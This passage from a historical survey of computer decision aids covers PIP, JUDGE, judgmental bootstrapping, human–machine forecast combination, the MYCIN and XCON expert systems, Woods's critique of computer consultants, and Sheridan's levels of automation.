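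Edwards recruited 75 male students, gave them about ten hours of training and kept the 36 who scored highest in a difficult examination. Thirty-four of them finished. They worked through 18 scenarios of 60 reports each, and every scenario started from odds of 5:1 in favour of peace over each war. One group gave likelihood ratios for the computer to multiply, and the other groups combined the evidence in their heads. The table shows the odds that each group's answers implied when PIP's odds had reached 99:1 in favour of a war.

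| What participants gave after each report | Who combined the evidence | Odds on war |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios (PIP) | computer | 99:1 |
| Probability of war | participant | 4.6:1 |
| Odds on war | participant | 4.0:1 |
| A fair price for insurance against war | participant | 1.9:1 |

Edwards intended the insurance group to be as close as he could get to existing practice, in which a commander looks at the reports and decides what to do. The journal version, *Probabilistic information processing systems* by Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968), gives 4.5:1 for the next best system.

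All four groups largely agreed about which wars the evidence favoured, with correlations of at least 0.85 between PIP and the others. PIP's odds moved further on the same evidence, which Edwards called greater efficiency. But a system that exaggerated every report would have looked efficient too. Nobody could calculate the correct odds because the reports were fictional, and Edwards acknowledged that he could not tell which group was biased. Laboratory tasks with known answers provide a partial check. Lawrence Phillips found that PIP's odds in such tasks were sometimes more extreme than the correct ones and sometimes less, but roughly comparable, and Gloria Wheeler found them nearly optimal in 1972.

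The experiment also avoided PIP's main weakness, its difficulty with reports that depend on one another. Edwards had asked for largely unrelated reports to keep the results simpler, and he called this the least realistic feature of the design.

In a follow-up, 11 of the same participants gave likelihood ratios, six of whom could see the computer's current conclusion while doing so. Those six moved the odds about two-thirds as far, on a logarithmic scale, as the five who could not see it. They seem to have adjusted their ratios until the display showed the conclusion they wanted. Edwards therefore advised designers to hide the conclusion from the estimators, though he expected this to be hard to enforce.

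### JUDGE: people value the targets and the computer sends the aircraft

Whereas PIP produced a diagnosis, a related system called JUDGE chose an action. Power and colleagues expand the name as Judged Utility Decision Generator. JUDGE handled unpredictable requests for aircraft to support ground troops. An expert put a value on each target as it appeared, and the program decided how many aircraft to send.

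An aircraft sent now is not available for later requests. Suppose a target is worth 100 points, one aircraft has a 50 per cent chance of destroying it, and two have a 75 per cent chance. The first aircraft adds 50 points on average and the second adds only 25. If an aircraft held in reserve would add 30 points on average from later requests, the program should send one and keep the other. A dispatcher has to repeat this comparison for every request while estimating what requests will come later in the day.

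Miller, Kaplan and Edwards tested the program in 1967 and 1969 with US Air Force pilots and officer cadets. Some participants valued the targets and allocated the aircraft themselves, while others only valued the targets and the program used their values to allocate the aircraft. Fischer and colleagues report the results as a share of the score possible with perfect knowledge of all future requests. People who allocated the aircraft themselves reached 40 to 50 per cent, and the program reached 85 to 90 per cent.

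This is a large difference on a task that suits a computer well. However, the experiment tested only the allocation. If an expert overvalued bridges, JUDGE would have optimized the allocation for his mistaken values. JUDGE also gave people less say than PIP did, because the program made the allocation and, in the experiments, nobody reviewed it before the simulated aircraft left.

### Scoring options by weighted values

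Judgmental systems can also combine people's values when there is little uncertainty about the facts. The usual method is multi-attribute utility. People list what matters in a decision, give each option a score vᵢ on each point, and give each point a weight wᵢ. The computer then calculates

U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

and ranks the options by U. Four doctors helped to build such an index for the severity of burns, using the size and place of the burn and the patient's age and medical history. Its ranking of 28 imaginary patients correlated at 0.92 with the doctors' own, and among real patients those with worse scores were less likely to survive. The survival figures are the better evidence, since a model built from doctors' opinions should agree with those doctors.

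The US Marine Corps adopted a much larger model for judging whether units were ready for combat. It used up to 800 ratings for an infantry battalion, far more than Fischer and colleagues thought necessary. Officials said the model cut evaluation work by an estimated 75 per cent.

### Why few organisations adopted PIP

The intelligence analyst Zlotnick read about PIP and tried it on the reports that had preceded the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The result suggested that the United States might have had earlier warning of the missiles. However, Zlotnick already knew about the missiles when he ran the test, and interest in his agency faded. At another agency, Clinton Kelly and Cameron Peterson had more success by introducing probabilities gradually. They began by showing analysts that the same words could mean very different things to different people. For example, two people had jointly written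 that a ceasefire was holding but could be broken within a week. One meant a 30 per cent chance of collapse and the other meant 80 per cent.

Likelihood ratios proved harder to introduce. Estimating one means assuming that a hidden state of affairs produces the reports, as a bag produces the chips drawn from it. But causes often seem to analysts to run the other way. More troops on the border between China and the Soviet Union make a war more likely partly because troops provoke incidents, so it feels unnatural to ask how likely the troops would be if a war were coming.

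Kelly and Peterson also ignored Edwards's advice to hide the computer's conclusion from analysts. Hiding it improves the numbers analysts supply, but it also leaves analysts responsible for a prediction they haven't seen and can't check, which Kelly and Peterson thought unreasonable.

A later warning system tracked 120 indicators and gave a probability for each of several hostile actions. Its first users, analysts at a major command headquarters, were uneasy with such exact figures. Fischer and colleagues wondered whether the analysts distrusted the model or missed the flexibility that vague words had given them.

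The designers also could not prove that the systems worked, because important decisions rarely repeat and few organisations will make the same decision twice to compare methods. Fischer and colleagues, who had helped to build several of these aids, conceded that nobody knew whether the aids had improved real decisions. Medical systems were easier to test because patients' outcomes eventually become known. For thyroid disease, a Bayesian program that used likelihood ratios estimated by doctors was about as accurate as one that used ratios from a large sample of records, and the estimates were much cheaper to collect.

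Even good evidence often failed to persuade experts. Ayton and Pascoe quote the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who said the effect of Meehl's line of research on clinical practice was "almost zilch". Dawes thought highly trained clinicians found it hard to accept that they could not beat a procedure for adding up cues. A doctor may also see a formula with a known error rate as riskier than her own judgment, whose error rate nobody has measured.

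### Bootstrapping: a model of the expert

PIP needs experts to judge every new case. Judgmental bootstrapping needs them only once. An analyst collects an expert's past judgments, such as ratings of several hundred applicants, along with the facts the expert had about each. The analyst then finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

From then on, the formula rates new cases in the expert's place. It often does better than the expert, even though it uses no information about which applicants later did well.

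This is possible because an expert's rating contains both a policy and some noise from tiredness, distraction or the last case she saw. The formula keeps the policy and drops the noise. If the noise is unrelated to the outcome, then

expert's accuracy = model's accuracy × consistency

where all three are correlations, and consistency means the correlation between the expert's ratings and the model's. With a model accuracy of 0.40 and a consistency of 0.80, the expert's accuracy is 0.32. The advantage disappears if what the formula drops is real insight, such as noticing a glowing letter from a referee who never praises anyone.

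Lewis Goldberg tested the method in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. Their judgments correlated with the actual diagnoses at 0.28 on average, compared with 0.31 for the models of the psychologists. A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so bootstrapping is most useful when there is no record of outcomes.

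Dawes applied it in 1971 to admissions to the psychology doctorate at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the teaching staff's later ratings of the students, while the predictions of a model of the committee correlated at 0.25. Both correlations are probably low partly because the committee had admitted only applicants it thought strong, so the students differed less from one another than the full pool of applicants did. Dawes also found a score below which the committee had not admitted anybody. About 55 per cent of applicants scored below it, so the model could have rejected them without rejecting anyone the committee had admitted.

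Dawes then put all the variables on a common scale and gave them equal weight. The accuracy of this method was 0.48 for the Oregon students, nearly twice that of the committee's model, and 0.34 for Goldberg's patients. The experts knew which facts mattered and in which direction, but their weights added little, and at Oregon they made the predictions less accurate. Designers now train models on people's labels and preferences, an approach similar to the committee's model but with far more flexible formulas.

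In a bootstrapped system, the experts influence a new case only through their past judgments. The formula's result is final unless the organisation appoints somebody to review it. The Oregon committee could have used the formula to reject the weakest 55 per cent and made the final decision on everyone else itself.

### The computer forecasts and the person adjusts

Many companies use the opposite order, with the formula first and the person second. A program forecasts next month's sales of each product from past sales, and a planner then changes the figures she disagrees with. She has the final say, but the computer's forecast stands if she does nothing.

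Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied this practice in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), using more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. This makes sense if planners make large changes when they know something the program doesn't, such as the date of a promotion. A planner who raises a forecast from 1,000 to 1,300 probably has such information. If she changes it to 1,020, she may only be reacting to a random movement in last month's sales.

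Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. Because the records came from ordinary work, they show what planners do when their decisions affect real stock. But nobody assigned the adjustments at random, so the study can't show what a rule against small changes would have achieved. The researchers also developed statistical corrections for the biases, so that formulas would be applied both before and after the planner's adjustment.

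Letting people adjust a forecast may also persuade them to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted how well school students had done in a mathematics test, and their pay depended on accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In another experiment, about as many people chose the model when the limit was 2 points as when it was 10.

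People apparently wanted some control but cared little how much. A designer could therefore win acceptance for a good model and prevent large errors by letting people adjust its forecasts only slightly. But the planners at Fildes's companies made their most useful changes when they moved the forecast a long way. A tight limit suits a task like predicting the test scores, where people have little information beyond what the model uses, but it would be a poor choice for a planner who has just heard about a sales promotion.

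### Averaging human and machine forecasts

An organisation can collect separate forecasts from a manager and a model and combine them by formula, instead of letting one correct the other. Blattberg and Hoch tried this in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990) with forecasts of fashion sales and coupon use at five companies. A simple average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either alone. The benefit depends on the manager and the model making different mistakes, as with the crowds whose members picked their own aids.

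*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin et al., 2023) describes a larger system of this kind. Over eight months, 1,085 people answered 398 questions about world events, and a program combined their forecasts with those of statistical models, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. The combined forecasts were more accurate than those of a comparison group without machine predictions. The program produced the final probability, much as in PIP, but people supplied whole forecasts instead of likelihood ratios.

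More recent systems use a language model as the machine. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with help from a chatbot, and each person decided on the final forecast. People who used either of two assistants built on GPT-4 Turbo were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group, whose weaker chatbot gave no numerical predictions. The researchers instructed one assistant to forecast well and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. When they excluded one unusual question, the first assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the second by 29 per cent. Six questions are too few to settle how much the quality of the advice matters, and the models are now old.

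*AIA Forecaster* (Alur and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to search the news and produce a probability. On questions from busy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a joint forecast, the system was less accurate than the market. But a formula that gave a weighted combination of the two forecasts was more accurate than the market alone. A weaker forecaster can therefore still be worth including if it adds information the stronger one has missed. Each trader influenced the combined forecast through the market price, but no individual could override it.

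As with the full barracks, combining forecasts can give the machine too much weight if the person sees its forecast first. Suppose the machine forecasts 40 and a person who hasn't seen this would say 60. An equal average is 50. If she sees the machine's forecast first and moves halfway towards it, she says 50 and the average becomes 45. The machine's forecast now has three-quarters of the weight and her own judgment has one-quarter, even though the formula is still an equal average. An organisation that wants her independent judgment has to collect it before showing her the machine's forecast.

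## Expert systems: the computer asks, concludes and advises (1970 to 1990)

Expert systems store experts' general knowledge and need only the facts of each new case from the user, whereas judgmental systems take numbers from experts, such as likelihood ratios or ratings.

The best-documented example is MYCIN, which doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University began to design in 1972. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called it the "granddaddy of expert systems" in his *Foreword* to a 1984 book about the project. MYCIN advised on drugs for severe infections, at first of the blood and later meningitis, an infection around the brain. For the first day or two, the laboratory often cannot identify the organism responsible, so the doctor has to choose drugs that cover the most likely and most dangerous organisms.

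Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of MYCIN's designers, edited the book. As they explain in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the group first wanted a program that would check prescriptions and warn about unsuitable ones. It would have needed data from three separate computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. The doctor's job of answering the machine's questions, which critics later attacked, began partly because having a doctor type in the data avoided the trouble of linking these computers.

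### Rules and backward chaining

MYCIN kept its medical knowledge separate from the program that reasoned with it. The knowledge consisted of about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations* (1977), print Rule 009, which in slightly plainer words runs:

> If the organism's Gram stain is negative and its shape is round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

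The Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups, and one species of *Neisseria* causes meningitis.

A program can apply such rules forwards, starting from the facts and drawing every conclusion they allow. MYCIN mostly worked backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. In one of Scott and colleagues' examples, the goal is to identify an organism from a patient's blood. The program looks up every rule that could identify it. Rule 009 depends on the Gram stain, which no other rule can work out, so the program asks the doctor. The organism is Gram-negative but rod-shaped, so Rule 009 does not apply.

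Rule 003 depends on the organism's broad category, so the program makes finding that category a new goal. Rule 037 can determine the category for a Gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen, provided the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. The program already has the first three facts, so it uses its fifteenth question to ask the doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

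Working backwards avoided many irrelevant questions, since the program asked only for facts that some rule needed. But the rules also fixed the order of the questions, so a doctor who knew something decisive had to wait until the program asked for it.

### Certainty factors

The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor. To obtain such a number, the designers asked an expert how much more strongly she would believe the conclusion once she knew the premises were true. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis h, the number is roughly

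CF = (P(h given the evidence) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If the probability of *Neisseria* rises from 10 to 64 per cent, the doubt falls from 90 to 36 per cent, and the certainty factor is 0.6.

When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the program combines them as

x + y(1 − x)

With 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a doubt of 0.4, and the second removes half of it. The order of the rules does not affect the result. If a rule's premise is uncertain, the program multiplies the rule's factor by the premise's certainty, so a rule with a factor of 0.8 and a premise with a certainty of 0.5 contributes 0.4.

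Probabilities combine differently. With a starting probability of 10 per cent, certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to likelihood ratios of 16 and 11. If the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, multiplying these ratios, as in Edwards's PIP, gives a probability of about 95 per cent, whereas a certainty factor of 0.8 corresponds to 82 per cent. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book, Buchanan and Shortliffe conceded that their attempt to justify the method by probability theory was flawed. They had also come to think that the numbers mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated.

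They defended the method on practical grounds. Experts could not supply all the numbers needed for a full calculation of probabilities and consequences. MYCIN's advice also did not depend on distinctions as fine as 0.7 versus 0.8, so four or five degrees of strength were enough. The factors could sort organisms into strong and weak candidates, but the ranking within each group meant little.

Certainty factors also share PIP's trouble with reports that repeat one another. Thirteen rules with factors of 0.3 together raise any hypothesis to 0.99, even if they all rest on the same underlying fact. The people writing the rules had to look for such overlaps themselves. The program could also give weak evidence too little weight. It ignored any conclusion with a factor of 0.2 or less, to spare the doctor questions that would probably lead nowhere. Two rules with factors of 0.1 reach only 0.19, so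 together they could not put an organism on the list of possible causes.

### What "why" and "how" told the doctor

The designers assumed that doctors would not take advice from a program they could not examine. Whenever the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. In Scott and colleagues' example, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists the three facts it has already established, and prints the rest of Rule 037: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. If she types WHY again, the program shows the next step up in its chain of reasoning, which is Rule 003 and the goal of identifying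 the organism.

HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism grows with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for that conclusion and 0.2 for growth only without oxygen. When she asks about the Gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

The program could answer this way because it recorded every goal, the rules it had tried and whether each had succeeded. The explanation came from the same rules as the conclusion, so a doctor could trace a strange recommendation back to a mistyped answer or to a rule she disagreed with.

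The record did not explain why a rule was true. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, discussed this gap in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One of his examples is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and discolours them, but the rule includes only the drug and the child's age. A doctor who doesn't know the reason can't judge when to make an exception, for instance when curing a dangerous infection matters more than avoiding stained teeth.

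Clancey found the same problem when he used expert systems for teaching. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes his program GUIDON, which used MYCIN's rules to instruct medical students. The rules were good enough to solve cases but left out the causes and strategies a learner needed to make sense of them. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Swartout worked on a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Earlier programs had produced explanations from ready-made text or by translating their code into English. Swartout's program also kept a record of the medical reasons for its steps.

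### The blinded evaluation

The Stanford group tested MYCIN's advice three times. In the first two tests, described in *The Problem of Evaluation*, specialists reviewed its recommendations for 15 patients with blood infections and approved of about 75 per cent. But the specialists knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to apply stricter standards than they would have to a colleague, so nobody knew what score a human expert would have received.

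The third test dealt with both problems. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues used the records of ten patients with meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods had chosen difficult cases, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial ones. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford, who could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. They added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions for every case.

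Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They rated each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
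|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists on the faculty | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Trainee specialist (research fellow) | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Hospital resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating, but it led the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80. This is good evidence that its advice was about as good as the specialists', but weak evidence that it was better. All the scores were low because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case, four judges prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while four others rejected that prescription because they wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory identified the organism.

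The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but they prescribed more drugs than MYCIN did. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases were few. MYCIN also worked from summaries prepared in advance, whereas on a ward its advice would have depended on what a busy doctor noticed and typed. The researchers compared the quality of MYCIN's advice with that of doctors, but they did not compare doctors who had MYCIN's help with doctors who did not, so the study did not show what doctors would do with the advice.

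### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The group planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. It stopped developing the medical rules in 1978, a year before the favourable results were published. Buchanan and Shortliffe give several reasons. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions, and the number grew with every addition to the rules. Few doctors wanted to type so many answers, some of which were already stored on other computers in the building. A doctor could also get advice faster by telephoning a specialist.

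MYCIN also covered only a small part of medicine and needed expensive computers that hospitals did not have. The doctors its designers met every day worked in a teaching hospital with specialists nearby, and either did not need its help or did not want it. After the first three years, the group received funding for artificial intelligence research but not for the medical side, and its medical collaborators moved on. Buchanan and Shortliffe later thought they had been naive to expect that a proven need and a good program would be enough.

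The part of MYCIN without medical knowledge outlasted the rest of the system. The group released it as EMYCIN, a framework that other people could fill with their own rules. Wyatt, of University College London, credits this release and the group's publications with encouraging widespread experiments with expert systems in universities and companies in the early 1980s.

### XCON: configuring computers every day

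Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, began using an expert system in production in 1980. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had built it as R1, and the company called it XCON. Customers ordered the company's VAX computers as lists of parts, such as processors, memory, disk drives and cables. Every order needed checking because a list might lack a cable or contain parts that would not fit together.

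McDermott's *R1: A Rule-Based Configurer of Computer Systems* (1982) describes a program that took a customer's order, decided what had to change in it for the computer to function, and drew diagrams showing how to connect and arrange the parts. The program worked forwards from the order, and its rules usually determined what to do next, so it seldom had to try more than one arrangement.

People decided what the customer would buy and entered the order. Technicians then assembled the computer from the diagrams. When staff reported a mistake in a configuration, a team of developers corrected the rules. A configuration normally went ahead unless somebody objected, whereas MYCIN's advice had no effect until a doctor wrote a prescription.

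XCON avoided several of MYCIN's difficulties because its task put fewer burdens on the people involved, though its rules were not necessarily better. The order was already in electronic form, so nobody had to answer the program's questions. A technician could often see that a part was missing or did not fit, while a doctor whose patient recovered might never learn whether a different drug would have worked as well. The company that paid for XCON also received the savings.

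### The cost of rules

Both programs depended on people who could turn experts' knowledge into rules. Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the two doctors who supplied most of MYCIN's early knowledge, went through cases at regular meetings and stated the rules they thought they followed. Shortliffe quickly added these to the program so the doctors could see the consequences. By 1973 the group had run about a hundred cases, revising the rules whenever a case went wrong. Experts found it much easier to criticise a conclusion about a particular patient than to state a correct rule in the abstract, and the first versions of their rules were often too general.

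This work required a "knowledge engineer", someone who understood the program and knew enough medicine to question the experts. The Stanford group tried to replace this intermediary with tools that let experts edit the rules directly, but had little success. Buchanan and Shortliffe called acquiring knowledge the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. They had no method for reconciling experts who thought in different terms, so they appointed one person as "czar" to keep the rules consistent.

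The group had hoped that experts could add each rule independently. In practice, whoever wrote a new rule often had to take account of the existing ones, because the factors on related rules combined. Clancey recalled that people writing rules for such systems needed help organising them as well as thinking of them. With EMYCIN, later developers did not have to write the reasoning program, but they still had to extract the knowledge.

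Expert systems still needed work after they entered use. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed well, but its developers found it increasingly hard to modify. Medical knowledge also changes. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's good results partly to its recent knowledge, including a treatment that had appeared only in the latest specialist journals. That advantage would have faded within a few years unless someone kept adding rules.

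### Woods's criticism of the computer consultant

David Woods worked at the research centre of Westinghouse, whose managers had used Scott Morton's planning system. He thought the designers of expert systems had asked the wrong question. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) he analysed a hypothetical computer consultant that questions its user, offers a solution and perhaps explains it. He left readers to judge how closely existing expert systems resembled it, though he cited the evaluation of MYCIN as an example of how designers judged success.

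Woods argues that designers who want a machine that usually gives correct solutions concentrate on its reasoning. But the machine still needs data about the world and somebody to act on its conclusions, and designers usually leave both jobs to the user. She collects the data and filters out bad solutions, which in Woods's view makes her an interface between the machine and its environment.

Because the machine needs particular data in a particular order, it also controls the conversation. Woods cited studies in which such control harmed both the users and the performance of the whole system. He compared this with human advisers, citing James Alty and Michael Coombs's study of people seeking help from university computing staff. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and announced a solution. This usually solved some problem, but often not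 the one the person had. In the better sessions, adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

The user also has less authority than responsibility. She answers for the outcome but has little part in reaching the solution and can only accept or reject it. Woods called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind". Suppose a doctor doubts a recommendation from a program known to perform as well as specialists. If the patient dies, she is responsible whether or not she followed the recommendation, and if she overrode it, she will also have to explain why. She may end up accepting every recommendation because overriding is too risky, or looking for reasons to distrust the program so that she can reject them all. Woods noted that a doctor who refers a patient to a human specialist usually hands over both authority and responsibility. Other researchers had already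 observed the bind with simpler decision aids and in highly automated plants.

Even a user who feels free to override the machine must first be able to recognise a bad solution. Researchers in 1985 knew very little about how well people do this or how much expertise it takes. The machine's scores may not help. Woods pointed out that they often only rank the solutions, but the display can lead users to treat the gaps between scores as meaningful. Buchanan and Shortliffe also admitted that MYCIN's ranking of similar candidates was unreliable. The user could solve the case herself and compare answers, but then she would do all the work the machine was supposed to save.

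Her ability to filter may also decline, because a user who mostly enters data gets little practice at diagnosis, just as plant operators lose practice at manual control. Woods quoted an engineer's description of a program for laying out electronic circuits. The program completed the layout except for five wires, which it left to the human designer. The designer did not know why the program had put anything where it had, and had to rethink the layout from the beginning.

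Woods therefore wanted designers to judge the person and the machine as one system, which should perform better than either could alone. Yu and colleagues had not measured this joint performance. Woods also rejected the assumption that the user knows little. Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues, in *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making* (2023), describe the user of 1970s expert systems as a non-expert "feeding the oracle with clues". MYCIN's intended users were qualified doctors, and Woods would have called them partial experts, whose knowledge overlapped the program's and sometimes went beyond it.

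MYCIN clearly controlled the dialogue and gave the doctor the job of collecting data, as its designers agreed. The rest of the argument has less support. The double bind is a plausible account of the pressures on a user, with some support from other settings. Loss of skill was still an open question for expert systems, and Woods presented it as one. MYCIN provided no evidence on either point because no doctor had used it in practice.

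### How the builders replied

Builders of expert systems knew that users might reject even good advice, and relied mainly on explanation to win acceptance. Randy Teach and Shortliffe surveyed doctors for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981). According to Buchanan and Shortliffe, the survey confirmed that doctors would not accept such a program unless it could explain its reasoning, for reasons of legal liability and professional pride.

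Explanation partly answers Woods's criticism. A doctor who finds a wrong fact or a doubtful rule in the chain can give others a reason for rejecting the solution, rather than just a yes or no. However, the survey recorded what doctors wanted, and neither it nor the blinded evaluation tested whether explanations helped doctors tell good solutions from bad ones. A clear explanation may make a wrong conclusion more convincing. The machine also still controlled the conversation, and its explanations could not supply reasons that the rules left out.

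Commercial developers had reasons to make their systems explain less. Woods had heard some of them worry that a series of rule traces would let a competitor copy the product. Others feared that good explanations would teach users enough to leave and set up in competition.

Builders also added functions such as electronic forms and standard reports to make people more willing to use their programs. These could save a doctor time, but they did not help her judge the advice. Woods especially criticized a proposal to let doctors enter facts they considered important even if the program would not use them. This would have given doctors a feeling of control without changing the program's conclusion. He thought reluctance to use a program was often a symptom of a bad division of work, and that designers who blamed the user would miss the cause.

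By 1984 Buchanan and Shortliffe largely agreed with criticism of MYCIN's dialogue. They wrote that the program was often "too fully in control" and that the consultation put doctors in the undesirable position of asking a machine for help. Shortliffe's next program, ONCOCIN, advised on cancer treatment. Doctors entered data in any order on an electronic version of the flow sheet they already filled in for each patient. The group also experimented with letting the doctor propose a treatment first, with the program commenting only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own.

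## Supervisory control and levels of automation (1978 to 2000)

While MYCIN only gave advice, computers in power stations, chemical plants and aircraft were already operating valves and throttles themselves. The people who had once done this by hand mostly watched. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and steps in when needed.

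### From operator to supervisor

*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), which covers developments only up to the 1980s despite its publication date, describes the change from manual work to supervision in six stages. In the first, a worker does the job with her hands. In the second, she works through displays and controls, as a crane driver does. In the third, a computer between her and the machinery improves the displays and runs fixed sequences. In the fourth, the computer also answers her questions and closes the feedback loop itself for short periods. In the fifth, the computing is divided between one computer near the person, which helps her plan, write instructions and diagnose faults, and another at the machinery, which does the fast work. In the sixth, one person supervises several machines at once.

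Distance was one reason for the split. Sound travels through sea water at about 1,500 metres a second, so an operator who controls an undersea vehicle by sound from 3 kilometres away sees the effect of a command at least 4 seconds after giving it. The rule that limits a slow pilot (Kτ below π/2) then keeps K under about 0.4 per second, so she can make only very gentle corrections. If a computer on the vehicle closes the loop instead, the delay affects only her instructions and the vehicle's reports.

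T. L. Brooks was building a supervisory control system in Sheridan's laboratory in the late 1970s. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided a mechanical arm to the nut and recorded the position. The computer then made the arm grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer let go and repeated the turn. Otherwise, the nut was free. The operator supplied the position, the resistance threshold and the sequence of steps, and could take over at any time by pulling the control stick.

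### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a scale of such arrangements. (A teleoperator is a vehicle or arm that a person controls from a distance.) Sheridan later explained in his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2016) that they wanted to counter a popular idea that a system was either automated or not. In plainer words, their ten levels are:

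| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person has decided; it may then carry out her instructions | Considers the options and chooses |
| 2 | Works out the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Works out the options and recommends one | Chooses, and may ignore the recommendation |
| 4 | Selects a single action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
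| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time for the person to stop it | Stops it or lets it happen |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reads the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Asks, if she thinks of it |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it calculates that she should know | Reads any report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and reports only if it calculates that she should know | Reads any report |

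The steps between levels are uneven. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports to her afterwards. The largest change in authority comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless the person acts. At level 6, the computer acts unless she stops it, and from level 7 she has no chance to stop it.

Sheridan also used scales with fewer than ten levels. His *Forty-five years* has a scale of six, and *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) has one of nine. The wording changed too. In 1978 a person at level 6 had plenty of time to stop the action, whereas in the 2014 version she has a "restricted time" for a veto.

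### One overheating pump

Suppose a pump bearing in a chemical plant normally runs at 70 °C. It reaches 90 °C, and the computer's rules select "stop the pump". The operator is dealing with another alarm across the room and needs a minute to come back and check.

| Level | At 90 °C | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4, suggestion | The screen shows "stop the pump" | The pump keeps running |
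| 5, approval | The screen shows "stop the pump?" with a button for yes | The pump keeps running |
| 6, veto | The screen shows "stopping in 30 seconds" with a button to cancel | The pump stops after 30 seconds |
| 7, report | The computer stops the pump and shows a message | The pump has already stopped |

The operator has the final say at level 4, where she works the switch herself, and at level 5, where she only has to agree. At level 6 she has it only if she gets back in time. If she needs a minute to walk back and check but has only 30 seconds to veto, the computer's choice stands every time she is busy, even though the screen offers her a veto. This would hardly count as level 6 under the 1978 definition. Sheridan raised the same worry in 2014 about alerts for air traffic controllers, who would have to drop another task, understand the conflict, decide and contact the aircraft before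 time ran out.

At level 7 the operator can restart the pump, so she controls how long it stays off but not whether it stops. This may be enough control for a pump, but it would not be for a missile.

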